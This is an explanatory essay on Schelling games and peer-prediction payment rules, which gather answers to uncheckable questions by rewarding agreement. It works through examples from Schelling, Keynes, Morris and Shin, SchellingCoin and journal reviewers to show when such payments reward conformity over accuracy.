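# Schelling games for questions no one can check, and when they reward conformity over accuracy

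## What is a Schelling game, and why use one when no answer can be checked?

A Schelling game is a way to collect answers from a group of people when nobody can check them. An organiser asks several people the same question, has them answer separately, and pays each of them for giving the same answer as the others, or one close to it. The name comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who argued in 1960 that people are often good at making the same choice even when they cannot talk to each other. Researchers have since used such games to label images and forecast the effects of pandemic policies. Programmers have built them into blockchains (public ledgers that many computers keep jointly) so that contracts can pay out based on events in the outside world.

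Paying for accuracy works better than paying for agreement, but it requires a correct answer to compare responses against. People try paying for agreement because many important questions have no correct answer available in time.

### Paying for accuracy

A forecaster can estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, or the probability that it will rain in Berlin tomorrow. By tomorrow night, the organiser will have the ground truth about Berlin, meaning a correct answer that someone can observe and use for scoring, and can then apply a proper scoring rule. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the pandemic question as an example of one that nobody now forecasting will live to see resolved.

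A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she actually believes. The best known is the Brier score. In its simplest form, for a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, she has a 70% chance of scoring 0.09 (0.3 squared) and a 30% chance of scoring 0.49 (0.7 squared), for an average of 0.21. If she reports 90%, she scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, and her average worsens to 0.25. Reporting 50% also gives an average of 0.25. In general, for a belief *p* and a report *r*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report affects only the squared term, which is the penalty for misreporting and is zero only when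 *r* equals *p*.

Other people's forecasts appear nowhere in that formula. For this reason Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, advises organisers to score against the truth whenever they can get it: honesty is then the best policy whatever anyone else reports. (Strictly, this holds for forecasters who care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk may still shade her answer.)

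Small changes to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the Brier score stops being proper once a site multiplies it by each forecaster's rate of participation. If a question due to run for 100 days ends after ten, people who forecast during those ten days get credit for full participation instead of a tenth of it, so they can gain by stating high early probabilities for anything that would end the question early, such as a politician leaving office. Letting rivals' reports help determine the scoring rule also causes problems. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), a forecaster expects 0.6 of the normal score if the event happens and only about 0.45 if it doesn't. A forecaster in that position who believed the event had a 50% chance would do best to report about 57%.

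The organiser doesn't have to learn the true answer every time, however. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when the organiser applies it with only some fixed probability. Researchers who want honest guesses about whether ten studies will replicate can get them by promising to score the guesses on any study that someone later repeats, as long as there is some chance of a repeat.

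### Questions with no usable truth

The answer to the pandemic question comes too late. *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021), an Astral Codex Ten blog post, raises a further difficulty with the question of whether nuclear war will destroy civilization by 2100. Few people care how much money they will have in eighty years, and nobody can collect if the answer is yes. Lehmann gives a more everyday example, in which a manager asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment at the end of the quarter. The employee gets paid only if the firm survives, so she should say zero, whatever the state of the firm's finances.

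Counterfactual questions are worse, because waiting does not help at all. If a government imposes a mask mandate, nobody will ever observe how many people would have died without one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why it would be misleading to estimate the mandate's effect by asking for two forecasts, deaths if there is a mandate and deaths if there is none, and scoring the one whose condition comes true. Governments may be most likely to mandate masks when deaths are already high, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives could honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without. To isolate the policy's effect, the organiser has to ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately and how many if it did not, all else equal, and only one of those outcomes can ever be observed.

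Other questions have a true answer that the organiser can't check. Only the patient in a drug trial knows which side effects she felt. A police officer who was not at the scene has to rely on witnesses. And some questions are matters of judgement that no later fact will settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring people on which explanations are insightful and which forecasting questions are worth asking.

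Even the weather in Berlin is uncheckable when a computer program makes the payment. Ethereum is a blockchain that runs contracts as code, and *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014), a post by one of Ethereum's founders, points out that no amount of cryptography will reveal the temperature in Berlin. A contract that pays out on such a fact needs an oracle, a system that reports facts about the world to the blockchain. This differs from the pandemic question because millions of people know the answer and only the contract has no access to it.

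An organiser could try to avoid needing a new payment rule by finding out who forecasts well on checkable questions and trusting those people on the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasters in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and views about risk by 2100, which were all close to zero. Three years is a short record, and the next batch of questions resolves in 2030, but so far the more accurate forecasters have not tended towards either side in the argument about long-term risk.

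The organiser could also simply ask people and pay them a flat fee. Lehmann objects that forming a careful belief takes effort, and a flat fee gives a respondent (anyone who answers, such as a forecaster, juror or reviewer) no reason to make that effort. This overstates the problem, since many people answer surveys conscientiously without being paid, but the objection is stronger when a decent answer takes a week of modelling.

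A Schelling game scores each answer against other people's answers instead of the ground truth. The organiser compares each respondent's answer with those of one or more other respondents, called peers, and gives an agreement payment, a reward that depends only on how closely the answers match. The scores are available at once. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock emphasise that a team can learn within days how well it predicted another team's 25-year forecast.

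### Schelling's puzzles

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how separate people can arrive at the same answer, using the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such a place a focal point. In a Schelling game, the focal point is an answer that people pick because they expect others to find it the obvious choice.

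Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that he had designed a set of puzzles to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. He tried them on what he called an unscientific sample, for hypothetical prizes. When people had to choose heads or tails and match a partner's choice, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet a stranger in New York City without agreeing on a place or communicating, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling admitted that the station may have been popular partly because his sample lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Some puzzles produced less agreement. When people were asked to name any positive number, two-fifths chose 1 and the rest gave scattered answers.

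One of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles the voting systems that people later built. In a first ballot of five candidates, Robinson has 29 votes, Jones has 28, and the others have fewer. The voters don't care who wins. Each gets a reward for voting with the majority, if there is one, on the second ballot, and everyone knows that this is all anyone wants. As Schelling says of all these puzzles, "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so." Of 22 respondents, 20 voted for Robinson because of the one-vote lead. Schelling then tied the two leaders at 28, expecting confusion, but 16 of 18 respondents chose Jones, apparently because Jones was higher on the list. The candidates' merits played no part in either result.

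He found that a focal point must be both conspicuous and unique. Given a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. What is conspicuous also depends on who is looking. People lost on an irregular piece of ground would think of meeting at its centre of gravity only if they knew some mathematics.

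### The payoff table

Suppose two neighbours, Ada and Ben, have to say whether a builder finished a roof on time. Each receives a photograph in a sealed envelope. The photograph is that person's signal, which means evidence about the true answer that only one respondent sees. They answer without conferring, and each gets 1 if the answers match and nothing if they differ. In each cell, Ada's payment comes before Ben's.

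| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada says yes** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada says no** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table doesn't include the state of the roof, so the roof matters to Ada only as a clue to what Ben will say. If she thinks he will say yes with probability *q*, then yes earns her *q* on average and no earns her 1 − *q*, so she should say yes whenever *q* is above one half.

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no respondent can gain by changing only their own strategy. "Both say yes" is an equilibrium because if either Ada or Ben alone switches to no, the one who switches gets 0 instead of 1. "Both say no" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both are equilibria whether or not the builder finished the roof.

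A strategy can also depend on the photograph. If the photographs are clear and each neighbour reports what their own shows, their answers always match, and neither can earn more by answering differently. This is a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports their own signal or honest estimate. If both instead say yes without opening the envelope, their answers still always match and they earn just as much. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the answers do not depend on anyone's evidence. The payment gives them no reason to prefer the truthful equilibrium, and they have a reason to avoid it if opening the envelope takes any effort.

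Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the pandemic question. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, win a prize only if they all submit the same death toll. Each could write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three totals are equilibria, including 0.

### Truth as the focal point

The case for Schelling games rests on a guess about psychology, that of all the answers people could converge on, each person will expect the others to give the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* states that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the stable Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

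Karger, Monrad and colleagues try to make that expectation reasonable. Suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure. They argue that, setting random strategies aside, the only equilibrium left is for everybody to do the modelling. This is slightly too strong. If Anna writes 500 million while Bob and Charlie both write 0, nobody wins, and neither Bob nor Charlie can win by switching alone, so that outcome is an equilibrium too. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because Bob can win the prize only if he does the modelling. This version requires that at least one forecaster always does the modelling and that the others believe this.

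Buterin calls the truth "arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there". He compares the players to suspects whom detectives question in separate rooms. Suspects who tell the truth will agree on a thousand details without trying, whereas those who lie have to settle on the same lie. This argument is persuasive for questions with many possible answers, such as a price to several digits, but much less so for yes/no questions, where only one lie is available.

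### SchellingCoin

Buterin's post of March 2014 turned the idea into a protocol for an oracle, with the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency, as the example. It depends on a hash, a short string that a computer derives from some data. The same data always give the same string, but nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards. The protocol goes like this:

1. During one block (a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger), each respondent chooses a price, combines it with her account address, and submits the hash of the two.
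2. During the following block she reveals the price itself.
3. The protocol accepts the price only if it reproduces the hash she submitted earlier.
4. It sorts the accepted prices from lowest to highest.
5. It pays a fixed reward to everyone between the 25th and the 75th percentile, which is to say the middle half.

Three months later, Buterin (2014) published working code with some additions in *Advanced Contract Programming Example*. Respondents put down a deposit, and larger deposits carry more weight when the answers are sorted. The contract takes the median answer as the true price. Respondents whose answers fall in the middle half get their deposit back with a small reward, and the rest lose a little of theirs. In one example, a respondent who deposits a million units gains 90 for an answer in the middle half and loses 30 for one outside it.

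The post includes a small test with seven respondents. One of them seals a price of 135 and then reveals 4, which fails the hash check and drops out. Applying the rule to the other six gives this:

| Price revealed | Deposit | Running total of deposits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 200 | 200 | penalty |
| 126 | 900 | 1,100 | reward |
| 127 | 500 | 1,600 | reward; median |
| 128 | 300 | 1,900 | reward |
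| 133 | 300 | 2,200 | penalty |
| 135 | 150 | 2,350 | penalty |

Half of 2,350 is 1,175, which falls within the deposit behind 127, so the contract reports 127. It would have reported 127 and paid the same people even if the real price had been 90.

Sealing the answers prevents copying. If answers were public from the start, the safest way to land in the middle would be to wait and repeat earlier ones, and a careless first answer could become everyone's answer. When only hashes are visible, respondents are, in Buterin's phrase, "in the dark", and all they know in common is that the question asks for the price of ether. Each respondent hashes her address along with her answer, so a copier who submits someone else's hash cannot later prove that it is hers. The June version also adds a random number before hashing. Without it, a rival could take the limited number of plausible prices for that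 day and hash each with Ada's address until one matched.

Sealing hides what people submit, but it doesn't stop them from talking. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) objects that Schelling's idea applies where people can communicate little or not at all, whereas respondents on an open blockchain can chat on Reddit and sign binding agreements, which also makes bribery possible. Buterin considered letting anyone who learned a sealed price seize the deposit behind it, so that sharing the price would be costly. He left the rule out, partly because he expected cryptographic proofs to let a respondent show that her price was within a narrow range without revealing it.

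Respondents can distort the result even if they don't communicate. "The price of ether" is a little like Schelling's map with many crossroads, since exchanges differ and prices move by the second. Respondents who stand to gain from the result could nudge their answers in one direction and stay inside the middle half. Buterin suggests rounding to two significant digits, or naming one exchange and one minute. Naming an exchange makes the answer unique but ties the oracle to that exchange, and respondents may settle on one exchange even if the question doesn't name it. Buterin imagines bitcoin votes gathering around the price on MtGox because it is the most popular exchange. If hackers broke in and the price fell to $100 only there, respondents might still submit $100, knowing it was wrong, because the others had always followed MtGox.

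## Why does paying for agreement make people set aside what they know?

Paying for agreement rewards a respondent for predicting her peers' answers. What she knows about the question helps her do that only if they are likely to know it too. Economists have studied this problem since the 1930s, mostly in stock markets.

### Keynes's beauty contest

Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), compared professional investors to people entering a newspaper competition. The newspaper prints a hundred photographs and asks readers to pick the six prettiest faces. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of everyone who enters. A reader who wants the prize should therefore pick the faces she thinks the others will pick, even if she likes different ones better. The other readers are also trying to guess what everyone else will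 pick.

Keynes distinguished several levels of guessing. A reader at the first level picks the faces she finds prettiest, and one at the second picks the faces she thinks most people find prettiest. Readers at the third level try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people went on to the fourth, fifth and higher levels.

Keynes wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the stock market to value it at 20 in three months. He conceded that some people do invest on their best long-term estimates, but thought they had to work harder and run greater risks. He remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally," because the committees and boards that manage investment funds consider these investors rash even when they succeed and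 show them little mercy when they fail.

But unlike a respondent in a Schelling game, an investor with enough patience and money can profit from being right when everyone else is wrong, because a share eventually pays dividends.

Economists also use the name "beauty contest" for a different game, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67, and nobody should name a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't exceed about 44. Repeating this step eventually leaves only 0, so players can find the answer by reasoning alone.

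If the target is the plain average, players can't work out which number to choose by reasoning alone. A player who expects everyone else to say 37 should say 37, and the same goes for 12 or 90. Every number is an equilibrium, so the players need a focal point. It might be the truth, but Astral Codex Ten points out that it might also be "one thousand", just because that is a very round number.

### A model with public and private evidence

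Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned Keynes's contest into a model in which people care about both the truth and each other's answers. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, write the payoff in a slightly simpler form that leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the true answer is *θ*, a respondent answers *a*, and the average answer is *ā*. She tries to minimise

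(1 − *r*)(*a* − *θ*)² + *r*(*a* − *ā*)²

The number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a participant puts on agreement. At *r* = 0 she cares only about accuracy, and at *r* = 1 only about matching the others.

She has two pieces of evidence. One is a number *y* that is public information, meaning that every respondent has it and knows that the others have it. The other is her private signal, *x*. Each equals the true answer plus a random error. The precision of a piece of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so more precise evidence tends to be closer to the truth. Call the precision of the public evidence *α* and that of each private signal *β*. Her best answer follows in five steps, where E stands for what she expects given her evidence:

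1. Her expected loss is smallest at *a* = (1 − *r*)E[*θ*] + *r*E[*ā*], a mixture of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of the average answer.
2. Her estimate of the truth weights each piece of evidence by its precision: E[*θ*] = (*αy* + *βx*)/(*α* + *β*).
3. Suppose the others all put some weight *k* on their own private signals and 1 − *k* on *y*. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average answer is *kθ* + (1 − *k*)*y*, and she expects it to be *k*E[*θ*] + (1 − *k*)*y*.
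4. Putting steps 2 and 3 into step 1, the weight on *x* in her own best answer is (1 − *r* + *rk*) × *β*/(*α* + *β*).
5. In equilibrium she behaves like everyone else, so this weight must equal *k*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = *β*(1 − *r*) / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium when *r* is between 0 and 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves the same game for two people, so the result doesn't depend on having a crowd.

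Suppose the public evidence points to 100 and one respondent's private signal points to 200. The table shows what she should answer when the two are equally precise and when her signal is nine times as precise.

| Weight on agreement (*r*) | Equal precision | Private signal nine times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 147 |
| 1 (as a limit) | 100 | 100 |

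When the precisions are equal, the second row is easy to check. She thinks the truth is about 150. The others put a third of their weight on their own signals, which she expects to average 150, and two-thirds on 100, so she expects their answers to average about 117. Halfway between 150 and 117 is 133.

In the last row, her own evidence has no effect at all, however good it is.

### Why the private signal disappears

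Keynes's levels of guessing explain the last row. When the public and private signals are equally precise, the respondent's own estimate is 150. She knows the others have also seen the 100, and she expects their private signals to be scattered around the truth, which she puts at 150. She therefore expects their estimates to average about 125. By the same reasoning, she expects them to think the average estimate is 112.5. The next levels give about 106 and 103, and the sequence approaches 100.

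Each level of guessing halves the influence of her private signal, because the signal is weaker evidence of what others believe than of the truth, and weaker still of what they think others believe. The public evidence loses no influence, since she knows that they have it and that they know she has it. Morris and Shin show that her equilibrium answer is a weighted average of all these levels. The higher levels count more as the weight on agreement increases. She need not be timid or irrational, or believe that the public figure is right, for this to happen.

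The proof doesn't cover *r* = 1. There the game turns back into guessing the plain average, and any number that everyone gives, such as 100 or 57, is an equilibrium. But the respondents can't settle on answers that give their private signals any fixed weight above zero. If everyone else gave those signals a weight of one half, one respondent's best reply would be to give hers a quarter, and then the others would do better with an eighth.

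This happens only when there is some public evidence. With none, the formula puts full weight on the private signal for any *r* below 1. An organiser can seldom remove all public evidence, since respondents usually have some published figure or common assumption to rely on.

A respondent may also rely on public evidence because of how someone else gets paid. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), each person cares more about matching some people than others. People respond more to the public signal when those they want to match have stronger reasons to coordinate, or when those people's own contacts do.

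### When publishing evidence makes the answers worse

The organiser would like something close to the opposite. Morris and Shin work out the weight on private signals that would bring the average of *n* answers as close as possible to the truth, which is *nβ*/(*α* + *nβ*). With a hundred respondents and equal precision, that is 99%, so the respondent who saw 200 should answer 199. The errors in a hundred private signals largely cancel when the organiser averages them, but the error in the public figure stays however many people repeat it. (This assumes that the private errors are unrelated. If all the respondents learned their trade from the same textbook, they may share its mistakes.)

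Paying for accuracy doesn't produce 199 either, because each respondent does best by answering 150. But an organiser who knows the public figure and the two precisions can calculate the 200 from the 150. She could in principle do the same with an answer of 109. If everyone answers 100, their answers don't contain the information she needs to do this.

Public evidence can even make individual answers less accurate. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and respondents have only their private signals, which they report unchanged, with an average squared error of 1. The organiser then circulates a vague report with 8% of the precision of a private signal. Respondents who cared only about accuracy would give the report about 7% of the weight in their answers. These respondents give it 44% because they know the others have read it too, and by Morris and Shin's formula the average squared error rises to 2.8. The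 report would need 80% of the precision of a private signal for the answers to be as accurate as they were without it.

Morris and Shin argued that institutions such as central banks should sometimes withhold information. Myatt and Wallace (2008) disagreed, finding that withholding information completely is never best. But they measured success by how close economic output stays to its natural level, which is a different goal from getting accurate answers. An organiser who wants to know *θ* therefore has more reason to worry about Morris and Shin's result.

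*Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (Myatt and Wallace, 2012) also treats evidence as more or less public, rather than strictly public or private. In its model, each source has a quality, which is how precisely it identifies the truth, and a clarity, which is how closely people who consult it agree on what it says. A technical appendix might have high quality and low clarity, and a newspaper headline the reverse. People choose which sources to study, and studying them takes effort. They choose the clearest sources available, even inaccurate ones. As the motive to coordinate grows, they consult fewer sources, and what they learn becomes more public.

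So agreement payments affect what people bother to find out, as well as what they report. Morris and Shin similarly argue that people have little reason to acquire private evidence if it counts for little in the answer. The experiment in *Clarity trumps content* offered people a clear source and a more precise but less clear one. They neglected the unclear source even more than the theory predicts, but when choosing their answers, they gave its information more weight than the theory recommends.

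### A reviewer who sees a flaw

The same thing can happen with a yes/no question. Suppose a journal asks two reviewers to judge a paper and pays each of them 1 if their verdicts match and nothing otherwise. Everyone knows that 80% of submissions are good. A good paper seems "sound" to a reviewer with probability 0.9, and a bad paper seems sound with probability 0.3, because some flaws are hard to spot. Given the paper's quality, the two reviewers' impressions are independent.

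Imagine 1,000 submissions, 800 of them good and 200 bad. On average, the two reviewers' private impressions would be as follows:

| | Second reviewer sees "sound" | Second reviewer sees "flawed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer sees "sound"** | 666 | 114 | 780 |
| **First reviewer sees "flawed"** | 114 | 106 | 220 |

The first reviewer sees "flawed" 220 times. The paper is good in 80 of those cases and bad in 140, so when she sees a flaw, she should believe there is a 64% chance that the paper is bad. But the other reviewer sees the same paper as sound in 114 of the 220 cases, or 52%. If she expects him to be honest, saying "sound" will match his answer 52% of the time and saying "flawed" only 48%. She should therefore call the paper sound even though she thinks it is probably bad.

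Her two beliefs are consistent. If the paper is good, her colleague will almost certainly judge it sound, and if it is bad, he still has a 30% chance of missing the problem. Across both possibilities, he is slightly more likely to judge it sound than not.

A gap of four percentage points can be enough to make both reviewers set aside what they see, because he can do the same arithmetic as she can. Once she expects him to say "sound" whatever he sees, saying "sound" always earns her the payment and saying "flawed" never does. Both are also paid more often this way, since honest reviewers would agree on 772 of the 1,000 papers, while reviewers who always say "sound" agree on all of them. The journal loses a useful warning, because 98 of the 106 papers that both reviewers would honestly call flawed are bad.

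In general, when an organiser pays for matching one peer and every match earns the same amount, honesty is an equilibrium only if each respondent's own signal is also the signal her peer is most likely to have. In symbols, for every signal *s* she might see and every other signal *s′*,

Pr(peer sees *s* | she sees *s*) ≥ Pr(peer sees *s′* | she sees *s*)

A reviewer who sees "sound" easily passes this test because her colleague agrees with her 85% of the time, but a reviewer who sees "flawed" fails it.

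The condition can fail even though her signal is informative about his. Before reading the paper, she would give him a 22% chance of seeing a flaw, and after seeing one herself she gives him 48%. Her evidence has more than doubled the probability, but not taken it past one half. (The payment rules in the next section make use of that rise.)

Paying for agreement works worst when an organiser wants someone to point out the unusual case. If the reviewers were just as perceptive but between about 14% and 78% of the papers were good, honesty would be an equilibrium. Above that range, a reviewer who spots a flaw would expect to earn more by keeping quiet. Below it, a reviewer who finds a paper sound would expect to earn more by calling it flawed.

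The result also depends on whom the reviewer has to match. If the journal paid her for matching the majority of three honest colleagues, "flawed" would have a 51% chance of matching and "sound" 49%, because a majority of three is less likely than a single reader to miss a real problem. But a panel whose members always say "sound" would still collect every payment.

### Common knowledge

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed the ESP game in the early 2000s, and it has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. Two strangers see the same image, type words for it, and score when their words match. Someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know what a woodcock is. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) study what information such games can reliably elicit.

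They call a two-person Schelling game "output agreement" and conclude that it elicits common knowledge, which means facts that both people know, that both know they both know, and so on without end. When two players see a picture of a dachshund and both can tell dogs from other animals, it is common knowledge that the picture shows a dog, but the breed is not common knowledge if only one of them can recognise a dachshund.

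Their first theorem is that, for any question and any pattern of evidence, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both people give the correct answer according to what is common knowledge between them. Both can work out that answer, so their answers match, and either would lose money by giving a different one. In the reviewer example, the only common knowledge is the share of papers that are good, 80%, and how often reviewers make mistakes, so in this equilibrium both reviewers answer "sound" every time.

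The theorem is more encouraging for other tasks, such as transcribing a thirty-second recording or counting the cells in a microscope image, both of which Waggoner and Chen mention. Two competent transcribers will usually hear the same words, and each can expect the other to. The theorem is less helpful for the pandemic question, where common knowledge may not go much beyond the published death tolls of past pandemics.

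Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best choice without some assumption about how people's evidence is related. Suppose one person is an expert and the others know only what everybody knows. The others will give the same answers whatever the expert sees, so the organiser has nothing to compare her report with and can't make honesty strictly her best choice in every case. Waggoner and Chen also show that uninformative equilibria are a general problem. For any payment rule that doesn't depend on checking answers, if the game has an equilibrium when people have no evidence, then the real game has one in which everybody ignores their evidence.

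The common-knowledge answer is only one of the possible equilibria, though, and people who reason carefully may end up at a worse one. Waggoner and Chen give an example, retold here with Ada and Ben, the neighbours who have to say whether a builder finished a roof on time. There are three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Finished on time? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | no |
| B | 35% | yes |
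| C | 25% | yes |

Ada can tell A from the other two, so she always knows the right answer. Ben can tell C from the other two. When he knows only that it is A or B, "no" is slightly more likely, so he says "no" if he is honest.

Suppose Ada learns that it is B or C. She then knows that the builder finished on time. But B is more likely than C, at 58%, and an honest Ben would say "no" in B, so her best reply is "no". In A she says "no" anyway. Ben works out that Ada will always say "no", so he always says "no" too. Even in C, where both are certain that the builder finished on time, both deny it. Their common knowledge supports "yes", which is right 60% of the time, but they always answer "no", which is right only 40% of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be changed so that both people always give an answer that is almost always wrong.

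This doesn't happen when the question asks for the average value of some quantity and the payment falls with the squared distance between the two answers. In that case, a chain of best replies that starts from honest answers always leads to the common-knowledge answer, just as 150, 125 and 112.5 led towards 100.

### Respondents who know more than their peers

Astral Codex Ten argued in 2021 that a Keynesian forecasting contest penalises anyone who is smarter or better informed than average. A forecaster who overhears Vladimir Putin saying that he will start a nuclear war tomorrow should leave that out of her answer, because the other teams didn't hear it. She could make a fortune from the same information in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In the contest, she should also ignore a clever argument that war is less likely than people suppose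 if she doubts that anyone else will think of it.

The same post also gives the best case for such contests, which is that asking someone to predict what an equally smart person with the same information would estimate is much like asking for her own probability. That seems right, and it would make the contest harmless among people who had read the same things and were equally good at drawing conclusions from them. But such a group would have less need for many members.

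Karger and colleagues concede that forecasters in their scheme, who have to predict another team's median forecast, have an incentive to ignore private information, such as an untranslated article in an uncommon language. They propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it.

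This works for evidence that is merely hard to find. But if each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, the other team misses it about 60% of the time, and she goes back to ignoring it. The calculation also assumes that one person who finds something can persuade the rest of the team that it matters, which may be harder with a new argument than with a document.

Some people think this worry is misplaced. The opening post of *Decentralized decision making*, a thread on a forum for Ethereum researchers, proposes paying jurors according to how close their answers are to the median. Its author argues that jurors who can't talk to each other can get close only by studying the case and hoping that the others do the same. Another participant replies that this is a Keynesian beauty contest, in which nothing forces the result to match reality.

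The author answers that he has a simpler setting in mind, with a single source of information that anyone can study if they make the effort. His argument is much stronger with that restriction. If every juror who reads the file reaches the same figure, a juror can predict the others' answers well by reading it, provided she expects most of them to read it too. But paying for agreement still won't bring out anything that only a few jurors would notice. A juror who spots a forged signature on page 40 should let it affect her answer only as far as she expects the others to have spotted it.

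## Can a payment rule make honesty pay better than conformity?

Paying for a match is only one way to use a peer's answer. In the reviewer example, a reviewer who sees a flaw raises her estimate of the chance that her colleague saw one too from 22% to 48%. Payment rules called peer prediction use this rise by scoring an answer on how well it predicts peers' answers.

Economists and computer scientists have found many payment rules that make honesty an equilibrium. They have had more trouble making the truthful equilibrium pay better than the uninformative ones, which matters because respondents who can coordinate will probably choose whichever equilibrium pays most.

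### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a rule under which a reviewer still says only "sound" or "flawed". The journal does the rest:

1. It works out how likely her colleague is to give each answer, assuming that she has told the truth about what she saw.
2. It treats those probabilities as her forecast of his answer.
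3. It scores the forecast against the answer he gives, using a proper scoring rule.

One suitable rule is the quadratic score. If she answers *a* and he answers *b*, she earns

2*q*(*b*|*a*) − Σ *q*(*s*|*a*)²

Here *q*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that he sees *s* when she has seen *a*, and the sum is over all possible answers. For a yes/no question, this is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so higher is better.

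In the reviewer example, the journal turns "sound" into a forecast of 85% sound and 15% flawed, and "flawed" into a forecast of 52% sound and 48% flawed. She then earns the following:

| | Colleague says "sound" | Colleague says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| **She says "sound"** | 0.96 | −0.46 |
| **She says "flawed"** | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Saying "sound" places a confident bet on her colleague's answer, while saying "flawed" places a hedged one. After seeing a flaw, she thinks her colleague is about equally likely to give either answer, so she does better with the hedged bet, which earns 0.50 on average, against 0.28 for saying "sound". After seeing a sound paper, she earns 0.75 on average by saying so and 0.53 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. When she says "flawed", she earns slightly more if her colleague disagrees, because the forecast made on her behalf gave "sound" the higher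 probability.

The reviewer doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, but she has to trust the journal to do it properly. The journal must know how many papers are good and how often reviewers make mistakes, and the reviewers must share those beliefs. Miller and colleagues also assume that reviewers care only about their average payment. Finally, they assume that different signals lead to different forecasts of the peer's answer, a condition they call stochastic relevance.

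They point out that the journal can multiply the scores by any positive number, or add a constant, without changing which answer is best. Multiplying the scores lets the journal make effort worthwhile. A reviewer who never opens the paper does best by saying "sound", which earns her about 0.65 against an honest colleague. Reading the paper raises that to 0.70. If she values the effort of reading at $100, the journal has to offer about $2,000 per point to make reading worthwhile. A reviewer who says "sound" when her colleague says "flawed" would then owe the journal about $900. The journal could prevent this by adding a constant, but it would then pay more for every review.

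The uninformative equilibria still exist, though. If both reviewers always say "sound", each earns 0.96 every time, while honest reviewers average 0.70. Always saying "flawed" is also an equilibrium, but it pays 0.46.

### Fining a unanimous panel

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, worked out every equilibrium of the original rule for questions with two possible answers and found that there are always between seven and nine. Apart from honest reporting and everyone always giving the same answer, most of these equilibria involve respondents choosing at random some of the time, for example by reporting all of their "flawed" judgments honestly but only some of their "sound" ones.

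The proposed remedy has two parts. The first is a scoring rule chosen so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which answers depend at all on the evidence. One version, with constants calculated for the reviewer example, pays 1 when a reviewer and a randomly chosen peer both say "flawed", 0.40 when both say "sound", and nothing when they differ. Honest reviewers earn 0.37 on average, compared with 0.35 in the highest-paying of the partly random equilibria.

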